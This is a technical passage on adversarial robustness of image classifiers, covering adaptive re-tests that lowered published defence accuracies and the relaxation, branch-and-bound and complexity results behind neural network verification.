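Several recent re-tests have lowered published robust accuracies, some by a few points and others by most of the original value. In each case below, the second figure comes from an attack that took account of how the defence works.

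| Defence | Earlier accuracy | Later accuracy | What changed in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy classes, CIFAR-10 (Yu and colleagues, 2026) | 58.61% | 29.52% | it also lowers the dummy class's score |
| Dummy classes, CIFAR-100 (Yu and colleagues, 2026) | 25.20% | 10.55% | the same |
| Image compression, Hyperprior model (*Keep It Real*, 2025) | 78.84% | 0.98% | a substitute supplies the gradient |
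| Ensemble everything everywhere, CIFAR-10 (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) | 62% | 11% | standard methods against masked gradients |
| DiffPure (*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, 2024) | 70.64% | 55.96% | exact gradients, averaged over the noise |

The first case, from Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, has nothing to do with missing gradients. The defence gives a CIFAR-10 network 20 outputs, one real and one dummy for each class, and counts an answer of "dummy frog" as "frog". AutoAttack tries to raise any other output above the real frog's. The easiest one to raise is the dummy frog, which leaves the final answer correct. The margin that matters is

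max(s(frog), s(dummy frog)) − the highest score among the other 18 outputs.

An attack on this margin lowered accuracy to 32.01% in 100 steps, and a 1,000-step version lowered it to 29.52%. After three steps, the new attack had already lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did in 4,900, so AutoAttack's weaker result was not caused by too few steps.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tests a defence that compresses and reconstructs each picture before the network classifies it. PGD with the true gradients left accuracy at 78.84%, about the same as without an attack. A black-box version of PGD cut it to 48.76%, although an attack with less information should be weaker. When the researchers kept the defence in place but took gradients from a substitute network, accuracy fell to 0.98%. With other compression models in the study, which produce more realistic pictures, accuracy fell little under these attacks.

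An attack can also make a network look less robust than it is. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, corrected an earlier version of their report after a bug had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The table gives their corrected figure of 11%. The defence combines a network's internal results at several noisy resolutions, and the randomness masks the gradients. DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean each picture, is also random, so the re-test in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) averaged gradients over many runs. The re-test lowered the measured accuracy of a similar defence, GDMP, from 90.10% to 40.97%.

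Most networks hold up far better than these. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained. In its CIFAR-10 table for radius 8/255, the two figures are identical for 83 of 99 entries and differ by at most 0.13 points for another 11. Some of the 83 may have had no serious test beyond AutoAttack, but the 11 had a further targeted attack, which barely lowered their accuracy.

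The larger drops are mostly in entries that add an unusual component to a network. MeanSparse, for example, modifies the activations of an existing network. Under AutoAttack it seemed to raise the accuracy of the leaderboard's top network from 73.71% to 75.28%, but a better attack lowered the modified network to 73.10%, below the original. Adding a Neural ODE block to another network seemed to raise its accuracy from 66.58% to 71.28%. Testing the modified network on counterexamples computed for the original lowered its accuracy to 64.20%, again below the original.

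Each revision also reduces the share of unresolved inputs without any new proof. For the dummy-class network, about 29% of images moved from surviving to broken.

### The case for attacks

Attacks remain the usual test because they need little compute and work on almost any network. PGD with 20 steps and three starts takes about 120 passes per image. A larger network needs the same number of passes, although each one takes more compute. PGD needs only a gradient and Square Attack only the scores, whereas a verifier has to bound every operation in the network. According to De Palma and colleagues, accuracy under strong attacks is still the most widely used measure because verifiers scale poorly and their bounds are loose. Zhou and colleagues note that many verifiers run an attack first to avoid spending time looking for a proof that cannot exist.

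More attack queries can only lower a network's measured accuracy, so a partial test is sometimes enough to reject a network. Scionis and colleagues compared an established network, tested with 12,000 queries per image, with a new candidate tested with only 4,000. The candidate already had lower accuracy at every radius, so they rejected it after a third of the queries. A new attack might still lower the established network's accuracy below the candidate's. On small networks, where exact answers are available, researchers can measure how often PGD misses adversarial examples.

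## When a bound is too loose to certify

Most verifiers compute their lower bound on the margin from a relaxation, a simplified description of the network that also allows combinations of values the network can't produce. The bound is the smallest margin the relaxation permits. When it is zero or negative, that margin may come from a real input or from one of these impossible combinations. An incomplete verifier can't tell which, so it returns "unknown".

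A network small enough to check by hand shows how this happens. Its input is a single number x with original value 0, and the radius is 1, so x can be anything from −1 to 1. The margin is

M(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x).

Below x = −0.5 both units output zero and the margin is 0.2. Between −0.5 and 0 only ReLU(x + 0.5) is active, and the margin rises to 0.7. Above 0 both units increase together, so the margin stays at 0.7. The true minimum is therefore 0.2, and the input is robust.

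### Intervals

The cheapest relaxation is interval bound propagation, which keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each number in the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its midpoint μ and half-width r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

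μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. A ReLU layer then replaces the two ends of each range with their ReLU values. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so ReLU(x + 0.5) lies between 0 and 1.5. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The lowest margin these ranges permit is 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. Reaching it would require both ReLU(x + 0.5) = 0, which means x ≤ −0.5, and ReLU(x) = 1, which means x = 1. No single x satisfies both conditions, but the intervals don't capture the fact that the two units share an input.

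Gowal and colleagues avoid one source of looseness by bounding the margin directly from the last hidden layer instead of bounding the two scores separately. Suppose the score for "frog" is 3h and the score for "cat" is 2h, with h between 0 and 1. Separate bounds allow a frog score of 0 and a cat score of 2, for a margin of −2. Subtracting the formulas first gives a margin of h, which is never negative. Even with this improvement, interval bounds are often very loose on networks that were not trained to tighten them.

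### Linear bounds

A tighter description encloses each ReLU unit between straight lines. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values that can enter the unit. If both are on the same side of zero, the unit is stable and one line describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and its output obeys

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, and ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These three lines enclose a triangle, which gives the triangle relaxation its name. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the unit's graph, so no convex relaxation that considers only that unit can be tighter. Wong and Kolter's certificates for MNIST are based on this relaxation. Finding the smallest margin it allows is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably.

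For ReLU(x) in the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (x + 1)/2. The margin is then at least

0.2 + max(0, x + 0.5) − (x + 1)/2,

which is lowest at x = −0.5, where it equals 0.2 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.05. This is far better than −0.8 but still no certificate. At x = −0.5 the real unit outputs 0, while the upper line allows 0.25, and that difference is enough to push the bound below zero.

Another network has margin 0.2 − 0.25 · ReLU(x) on the same region. Its triangle bound is also −0.05, but here x = 1 brings the margin down to −0.05, so the input is vulnerable. A bound of −0.05 therefore doesn't distinguish a robust input from a vulnerable one. In real networks, an input can be vulnerable even when attacks fail. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 that PGD could not break at radius 0.1 with 200 steps and 10 restarts, although an exhaustive search found an allowed change that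 made the network classify it as a 2. Because that change exists, no sound verifier can certify the image, however tight its bounds.

Solving a linear program for every unit of a large network takes too long. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which avoids the solver by keeping only one lower line, αz, for each unstable unit, with the slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the numbers one layer earlier, and CROWN repeats the replacement until it reaches the pixels. The final linear function lies below the margin throughout the region. Its minimum there is its value on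 the original picture minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as for a classifier with no ReLU units. For a network with more than 10,000 units, this took about a minute on one processor core.

In the example, the replacement gives the linear function (α − 0.5)x + 0.5α − 0.3, whose minimum over the region is

0.5α − 0.3 − |α − 0.5|.

CROWN sets the slope to keep the lower line close to the unit's output. Since x + 0.5 ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, mostly above zero, it uses α = 1, and the bound is −0.3. With α = 0 the bound would be −0.8, no better than the interval bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced the optimised form, α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Here the best slope is 0.5, which gives a bound of −0.05, the same as the triangle relaxation.

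### Semidefinite bounds

Semidefinite relaxations also take account of products between units. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, set out the construction. A number z equals ReLU(s) exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, and z(z − s) = 0.

The limits on each pixel can also be written as a condition on its square, so the whole problem involves only single variables and products of two variables. The verifier collects all the products in a matrix P, with one row and one column for each pixel, each unit and the constant 1. If P comes from a single picture, it has rank one, meaning that its rows are all multiples of one row. The rank condition makes the problem hard, so the relaxation requires only that P be positive semidefinite. An average of the matrices of several pictures also meets this weaker condition, so the relaxation allows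 mixtures of pictures.

Such a mixture keeps the relaxation from certifying the example. In it, x is 1 a quarter of the time and −1 the rest of the time, so the average of ReLU(x) is 0.25. The average of x + 0.5 is 0, so the relaxation allows ReLU(x + 0.5) to be 0 for both values of x, although its real value at x = 1 is 1.5. The margin is then 0.2 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.05, the same as with the triangle.

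Splitting the region at x = 0 proves that the margin is always positive. If x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is zero and the margin is 0.2 + ReLU(x + 0.5), which is at least 0.2. If x ≥ 0, both units are on and the margin is 0.2 + x + 0.5 − x = 0.7. The exact minimum is therefore 0.2. Linear bounds find both 0.2 and 0.7. Intervals still fail for x ≥ 0, where they give 0.2 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.3, because they cannot cancel the two x terms. Branch and bound, the procedure behind most complete verifiers, makes such splits automatically.

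| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.8 | unknown |
| CROWN, α = 1 | −0.3 | unknown |
| α-CROWN or triangle | −0.05 | unknown |
| Semidefinite | −0.05 | unknown |
| Linear bounds after splitting at x = 0 | 0.2 | robust |

On networks with hundreds of units, semidefinite bounds can be much tighter than linear ones. Maleki and colleagues compared relaxations on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units at radius 0.1, where PGD left 90% of the images unbroken. Their own method lies between the linear and semidefinite relaxations. It tracks only selected products, at most 32 per hidden layer, and replaces the condition on the full matrix with conditions on 2 × 2 pieces, which a second-order cone solver handles quickly.

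| Relaxation | Certified | Unresolved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.31% | 77.69% | not given |
| Second-order cone | 52.31% | 37.69% | 0.31 minutes |
| Semidefinite | 86.15% | 3.85% | 329 minutes |

The network and the attack are the same in all three rows, so the fall from 78% to 4% comes entirely from the bound. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. The semidefinite matrix for this small network has 1,285 rows and about 1.65 million entries, and the solver needed five and a half hours per image.

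The linear verifier did even worse on an ordinarily trained network with two hidden layers. It certified no images at radius 0.04, while the second-order cone method certified 60% at radius 0.10. A proof at radius 0.10 also holds at 0.04, so most of the images the linear verifier failed to certify were robust well beyond the radius at which it failed.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) tries to get some of this tightness with less computation. It uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive better lines for CROWN-style propagation, so the final bound is still linear.

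### Where the looseness comes from

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, list three sources of looseness in linear verifiers. First, the verifier treats units as independent, giving each its own range and triangle, so the relaxation allows combinations of outputs that no input produces. Second, the triangle itself adds some error at every unstable unit. Third, the verifier has to compute ranges for the early layers before it can bound the later ones, so any slack in the early ranges carries over to the later ones.

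The effect of depth is easiest to see with interval bounds. A network can take two numbers p and q, each between −1 and 1, and replace them at each layer with their sum and difference, plus constants that keep every ReLU unit on. Apart from the constants, two layers return 2p and 2q, so ten layers multiply the original numbers by 32. Interval bounds double in width at each layer and reach a half-width of 1,024 after ten, which is 32 times too wide. Linear bounds are exact here because they track how each number depends on p and q, and every ReLU unit is stable.

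Linear bounds also become looser once units are unstable. The triangle's upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 for a range from −1 to 1, and 1 for a range from −2 to 2. Wider ranges in one layer therefore make taller triangles, which allow wider ranges in the next layer. Wider ranges also make more units unstable, since a range that should lie just above zero may extend below it.

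A larger radius has a similar effect because it widens the ranges from the pixels onward. In the one-hidden-layer network of Maleki and colleagues, raising the radius from 0.10 to 0.12 cut the share of images certified by the second-order cone method from 52% to 14%, and the share certified by the linear verifier from 12% to zero. Some of those images may have become vulnerable at the larger radius, so looseness may not explain the whole drop.

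### Limits that more computing does not remove

CROWN and similar methods only approximate the triangle relaxation's linear program, so solving it exactly could tighten their bounds. Salman and colleagues proved that the exact solution is the best bound available to any verifier that relaxes each layer's activation functions separately. The same limit applies to verifiers that solve the dual problem, a reformulation that approaches the same answer from the other side. The researchers computed this limit on real networks by solving a linear program for every unit, which took more than 22 years of processor time spread over a cluster.

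Solving the linear program exactly still left many inputs unresolved. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarially trained at radius 0.1, the fast approximation failed to certify 71.3% of test images and the exact linear program failed to certify 61.6%. Only 15.9% were misclassified, either without an attack or under PGD. The exact program therefore reduced the unresolved share from about 55% to 46%, but it required an enormous amount of computation.

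An exact solver, given an hour per image, partly resolved the 61.6%. It proved at least 27 percentage points robust. Another 16 points were images that the network misclassified or for which the solver or PGD found a counterexample, and the remaining 18 stayed open. On a network trained with the linear bound, the exact program failed on 17.2% of images, and the solver settled all of them. Misclassified or vulnerable images made up 14.5 of those 17.2 points, so looseness accounted for only about 3 points.

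Salman and colleagues also used ten images to search for the largest radius each method could certify. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, this radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded. Ten images is a small sample, but the gap persisted across architectures and also appeared on CIFAR-10, where it was 1.5 to 2 times.

A proof method can be too weak to certify true robustness claims whichever network is used. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove this for interval analysis in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, using points on a line whose classes alternate. For any ReLU network that classifies three such points, some true robustness claim about them has no interval proof. The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. If the points lie 2 apart and the proof must cover a radius of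 0.5 around each, no such network can have interval proofs for all the points once there are nine or more, although networks that are robust on all of them exist.

The triangle relaxation has a similar limit with two inputs. The maximum of x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). On the square where both run from 0 to 1, the true maximum is 1, but the triangle gives 1.5. This is because its upper bound is y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1. Rewriting the network doesn't remove the problem, because every finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) gets an inexact triangle bound on some box, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*.

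Verifiers can get tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation allows by constraining several units together. In the one-variable example, x + 0.5 is always larger than x, so ReLU(x + 0.5) ≥ ReLU(x). Adding this inequality to the triangles raises the bound from −0.05 to 0.2 with no splitting. Multi-neuron relaxations use inequalities like this one, but they take more computation because the number of possible groups grows quickly. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) therefore proposes them for only a small selection of units. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one unit at a time, but it gets a tighter relaxation than the triangle by considering each of the unit's inputs separately.

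These methods raise the limit on how tight a bound can be, but they don't remove it. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a network whose first layers turn a square of inputs into pairs (u₁, u₂). The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) can both occur, but their midpoint (1, 1) cannot. The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on every pair that can occur and 0 at (1, 1). A convex region that contains two points also contains their midpoint, so any convex relaxation of the first layers includes (1, 1). If the margin were |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| − 0.5, the input would be robust with a minimum margin of 0.5, but a layer-by-layer relaxation could never give a bound above −0.5.

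Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that handle many layers at once but cover only a fixed fraction of the network, and the proofs are machine-checked in Lean. Splitting the inputs into suitable pieces restores exact bounds, and stronger relaxations never need more pieces than the triangle relaxation does.

### Running cheap verifiers first

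Different relaxations can fail on different inputs, and a single sound proof is enough. Cascading Robustness Verification, the method of Maleki and Adibi, uses both facts. It runs the cheapest verifier on every input, passes on only those that it failed to certify, and repeats this with increasingly expensive verifiers. If Cᵢ is the set of inputs that verifier i can certify, the cascade certifies the union

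C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₜ,

which is at least as large as the largest of the sets. With N inputs, two verifiers and average times T₁ and T₂ per input, the total time is N·T₁ + (N − |C₁|)·T₂.

One study tested a linear verifier followed by a semidefinite one on two MNIST networks, each with 500 hidden units. The first, Grad-NN, was trained using semidefinite methods to limit its gradients, and the second, LP-NN, was trained using a linear bound.

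| Network and radius | Linear alone | Semidefinite alone | Cascade | Survived PGD | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-NN, 0.10 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 90% | 2% |
| Grad-NN, 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0% |
| Grad-NN, 0.20 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 72% | 4% |
| LP-NN, 0.10 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0% |
| LP-NN, 0.15 | 80% | 84% | 84% | 88% | 4% |
| LP-NN, 0.20 | 78% | 66% | 82% | 84% | 2% |

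At radius 0.10 on Grad-NN, the cascade certified as many images as the semidefinite verifier and cut the average time from 329 minutes to 191, because 42% of images never reached the semidefinite stage. On LP-NN, where the linear verifier did well, the time fell to 59 minutes. A semidefinite verifier with some of its constraints removed also certified 88% of images on Grad-NN, in 152 minutes, but removing one more constraint lowered the share to 42%.

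The LP-NN figures probably repeat those of Grad-NN. The semidefinite results for the two networks are identical at every radius, and so are the running times, to the hundredth of a minute, which is very unlikely for two separately trained networks. The main text and the appendix also disagree about how many of Grad-NN's images could be robust at radius 0.25. The main text's upper limit of 48% gives the unresolved share of 12% mentioned earlier. The appendix gives a PGD success rate of 58%, which leaves at most 42% and an unresolved share of 6%.

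The linear verifier's 42% on Grad-NN is also far above the 12.31% that Maleki and colleagues later reported for the same kind of network at the same radius. The two studies' results for the semidefinite verifier are much closer, at 88% and 86%.

The later study also refines the cascade. In the original, if a fast verifier rules out eight of the nine wrong digits, the whole image still goes to the next verifier, which may start again on all nine. The refined version, CORE, passes on only the digit that the first verifier failed to rule out. With linear, second-order cone and semidefinite stages, CORE matched the semidefinite verifier's 86.15% in 71 minutes per image, and in 45 minutes with some constraints removed.

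In the original cascade, an image stays unresolved only if every verifier fails on it, whereas in CORE it stays unresolved only if there is an incorrect digit that no verifier can rule out. One verifier may rule out the 3 and another the 5, so that together they certify an image that neither could certify alone.

The same rule makes the cascade depend on the soundness of every verifier in it. If a bug makes one of them wrongly certify an image, the cascade accepts the certificate and never runs the later verifiers on that image, even though a tighter one could have exposed the error.

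## Why exact verification also runs out of time

A complete verifier avoids loose relaxations by considering the on and off cases of each unstable unit separately. There can be billions of combinations, so complete verifiers also need a time limit.

### Writing a ReLU unit as a switch

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turn the robustness question into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Take an unstable unit whose input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Its output is h, and a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, records whether it is on. The encoding requires

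h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which with h ≥ z gives h = z. Since h can't be negative, neither can z. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and since h ≥ z, z can't be positive. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly. A stable unit needs no switch. The solver looks for pixel values and switch settings that bring the margin to zero or below, and if none exist, the input is robust.

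If the switch could take any value between 0 and 1, the same four inequalities would give the triangle relaxation. The exact problem is therefore harder only because the switch must be either 0 or 1.

The network from the previous section, with margin 0.2 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), has two switches and so four settings. The setting with only ReLU(x) on can't occur, because it requires x ≤ −0.5 and x ≥ 0. In each of the other three, the margin is linear, and a linear program finds its minimum quickly.

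The encoding depends on the ranges l and u, and tight ranges save a lot of work. Tjeng and colleagues compute them with intervals first and use slower linear programs only for units that still look unstable. On one MNIST network at radius 0.1, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds and about two cases per image, and never reached its limit of 1,200 seconds. When they instead computed the ranges as if the altered image could be any valid image, and applied the radius only afterwards, the average rose to 58 seconds and 650 cases, and about 0.5% of the images timed out.

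With the tight ranges, they obtained the first exact robust accuracy for an MNIST classifier at this radius. They found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and certified all the others, leaving none unresolved.

### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers and specialised verifiers both organise the cases by branch and bound. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, describe the version that most current verifiers use:

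1. Run an attack. A counterexample ends the run.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin with a relaxation. A positive bound ends the run with a certificate.
3. Pick an unstable unit.
4. Split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
5. Bound each case, and drop it if the bound is positive.
6. Return to step 3 for the cases that remain.

In the example, the attack finds no margin below 0.2 and α-CROWN gives a bound of −0.05, so the verifier has to split. Splitting on ReLU(x) is the same as splitting at x = 0, as in the previous section. Both cases get positive bounds, so the run ends without splitting the other unit.

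Each split produces cases with fewer unstable units. Once a case has none, its margin is a linear function, so the verifier can compute the minimum exactly, which is why the method is complete.

Which unit a verifier splits affects how soon the bounds turn positive. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes BaBSB, a verifier that computes quick bounds for the cases each possible split would create, then chooses the split with the tightest bounds. A verifier can also divide the range of an input value instead of splitting a unit. This works well for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, halving the range of every pixel value once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers for image networks mostly split units.

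### How the cases multiply

With k unstable units there are up to 2ᵏ cases, so 20 units allow up to 1,048,576. A machine that bounded 10,000 cases per second would get through those in under two minutes, but it would need 30 hours for 30 units and three and a half years for 40.

The verifier avoids most of this work by dropping each case once its bound is positive. If every case has a positive bound after ten splits, it computes at most 2,047 bounds, whether the network has 40 unstable units or 4,000. The running time therefore depends mainly on how many splits it takes to raise the bound above zero.

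Those splits raise the bound by less the deeper they are in the tree, as *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes. Suppose the frog's first bound is −0.5, the first level of splits raises it by 0.06, and each further level adds 10% less than the one before. The bound passes −0.1 after 11 levels, with 2,048 cases, but it doesn't pass zero until level 18, with 262,144 cases. A verifier that reached −0.1 in ten seconds would need about 21 minutes to finish the proof.

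For the same reason, a faster program or a longer time limit often settles few additional inputs. Doubling the speed allows only one more level of splits in the same time. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports a method that cuts the average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, and a 30% cut allows about half a level more. Kaulen and colleagues ran three verifiers for up to 600 seconds on 500 CIFAR-10 problems from the Marabou benchmark. After the first ten seconds, each verifier settled only 11 to 15 more problems.

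The order in which a verifier visits the cases also affects how long it takes, but only for vulnerable inputs, because a proof of robustness has to cover every case. The method in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) starts with the cases that look most likely to contain a counterexample. This can trap the search in the wrong part of the tree, so a second version sometimes visits cases that look less likely to contain one.

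### What the hardness theorems cover

Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

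A problem is in NP if a suitable hint makes a "yes" answer quick to check. Here "yes" means that a counterexample exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses the on or off setting of every unit as the hint, which leaves a linear program to solve. The original proof used the counterexample itself, but that also requires showing that some counterexample has numbers short enough to write down. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method that always solved it would lead to fast methods for all of them, and most researchers doubt that one exists. The outlook is worse in one respect for robust inputs, because no known hint always makes robustness quick to check.

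The SAT ReLU benchmark shows why exact verification is hard. Each problem starts from a logic formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". A solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 when the example clause fails and 0 when it holds. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so a condition on its value can rule out fractional inputs. A network built from such pieces has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution, and deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete.

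Approximating the answer can also be hard. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee, on every network with n units, a certified radius within a factor of about ln n of the smallest change that produces a counterexample. For 10,000 units, that factor is about 9.2. The theorem applies when the limit is on the sum of all the pixel changes, a restriction that Li and colleagues omit when they cite it. It doesn't directly cover the limit on each pixel that most robustness tests use.

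These results show only that no fast method works on every network, not how long any particular trained network will take. Some large networks are easy to verify. Tjeng and colleagues could verify properties of networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units because most units were provably stable within the small region around each image, and because many wrong classes could be ruled out before the main search.

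Exact verifiers can handle even moderately sized networks built from hard logic problems. The SAT ReLU formulas have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, and the resulting networks have up to 700 hidden units. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 problems in the 2026 contest, with time limits averaging about 100 seconds per problem.

How a network was trained can matter more for exact verification than the radius. In tests by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled 918 of 929 images at radius 0.3 for a convolutional MNIST network trained to make proofs easier, using 1.5 hours of GPU time. For a fully connected MNIST network with ordinary training, it settled 767 of 947 images at the much smaller radius of 0.026 and took 41 hours.

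### Tighter bounds inside the search

For each case, the verifier can either spend longer computing a tighter bound or split again. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), which allowed most properties two hours on a single processor core, found that the tightest bounds were often worth the extra time on small networks, where the linear programs could be solved quickly enough. The 2021 branch-and-bound study tracked how much each split raised the bound and used this to decide when to switch to longer bounding runs. Current verifiers bound many cases at once on a GPU, a design that *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) traces to work by Xu and colleagues. The improvements behind α,β-CROWN mostly tighten each bound without losing that speed.

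β-CROWN makes the bound take account of the splits. Suppose the verifier splits the example on ReLU(x + 0.5) and looks at the case where that unit is on, so x ≥ −0.5 and the margin is 0.7 + x − ReLU(x). With the old upper line for ReLU(x), which is (x + 1)/2, the margin is at least 0.2 + 0.5x. Minimising this over the whole region gives −0.3 at x = −1, but that point lies outside the case. β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of the split condition and minimises

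0.2 + 0.5x − β(x + 0.5), with β ≥ 0.

Within the case, x + 0.5 is never negative, so the subtraction never raises the function and the bound stays valid. With β = 0.5 the x terms cancel, and the bound rises to −0.05. The verifier finds good values of β by gradient ascent, as it does for the slopes α.

Clip-and-Verify, a more recent addition, uses such conditions to shrink the ranges. In the same case, x ≥ −0.5 narrows the input range to [−0.5, 1], and the upper line for ReLU(x) drops to (2/3)(x + 0.5). The margin is then at least 0.2, which proves this case. Narrower ranges can also make other units stable, so they never need splitting.

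Cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove part of the relaxation without removing any counterexample, can also tighten the bound. One is ReLU(x + 0.5) ≥ ReLU(x), which raised the bound from −0.05 to 0.2 in the previous section's example. GCP-CROWN made it possible to use general cutting planes in fast bound propagation, but it relied on a mixed-integer solver to find them, which is too slow on large networks.

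BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), gets its cuts from cases that the search has already proved safe. Suppose a case is safe with unit A on, B off and C on. Any counterexample must then differ in at least one of the three settings, which gives the cut

a(A) + (1 − a(B)) + a(C) ≤ 2.

This cut adds nothing to the rest of the same search tree, where every other case already differs in one of these settings. But if the proof also works without fixing B, the cut becomes a(A) + a(C) ≤ 1. In the case with A and B both on, C must then be off, so the verifier can skip half of that case. BICCOS decides which units to leave out by scoring how much each one contributed to a proof, and it searches several trees to find more cuts. This produces hundreds of useful cuts, including on networks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane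 methods.

### What search added in the 2026 contest

SuperSimple, a baseline that Konstantin Kaulen entered in the 2026 contest, leaves out the search. It runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN on the regular track. SuperSimple was entered in 17 benchmarks and settled at least one problem in 16 of them, so the last two rows count only those 16.

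| | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks entered | 17 | 24 |
| Counterexamples, all benchmarks | 1,007 | 1,182 |
| Proofs, all benchmarks | 544 | 1,982 |
| Counterexamples, 16 benchmarks | 1,007 | 1,087 |
| Proofs, 16 benchmarks | 544 | 1,607 |

On the 16 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN found only 80 more counterexamples than SuperSimple but nearly three times as many proofs. Of those 80 counterexamples, 45 came from SoundnessBench, whose designers hid them from PGD, and 16 from SAT ReLU. On the other 14 benchmarks, the simple attack found all but 19 of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found.

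α,β-CROWN's extra proofs don't come from search alone. It also uses cutting planes and, on smaller networks, a mixed-integer solver, and it ran on a GPU while SuperSimple ran on an ordinary processor. The choice of problems also affects the comparison. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks had removed images that plain CROWN could certify. SuperSimple proved nothing on these benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN produced 127 and 139 proofs. On a malware benchmark without such a filter, the two tools produced 120 and 121 proofs, so search added almost nothing.

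Even with search, α,β-CROWN left 208 of the 3,373 regular-track problems without an answer. When one complete verifier fails on a problem, another may settle it. König ran three GPU-based complete verifiers with their default settings on 2,500 MNIST problems at radius 0.012. At least one verifier settled 2,308, but only 948 were settled by all three. With unlimited time, each verifier should settle all 2,500.

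### Stopping hopeless runs early

Timeouts take up most of the computing time. In the tests by Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN used 326 hours of GPU time on 7,519 problems and settled 5,785 of them. The other 1,734, at ten minutes each, account for about 289 of those hours.

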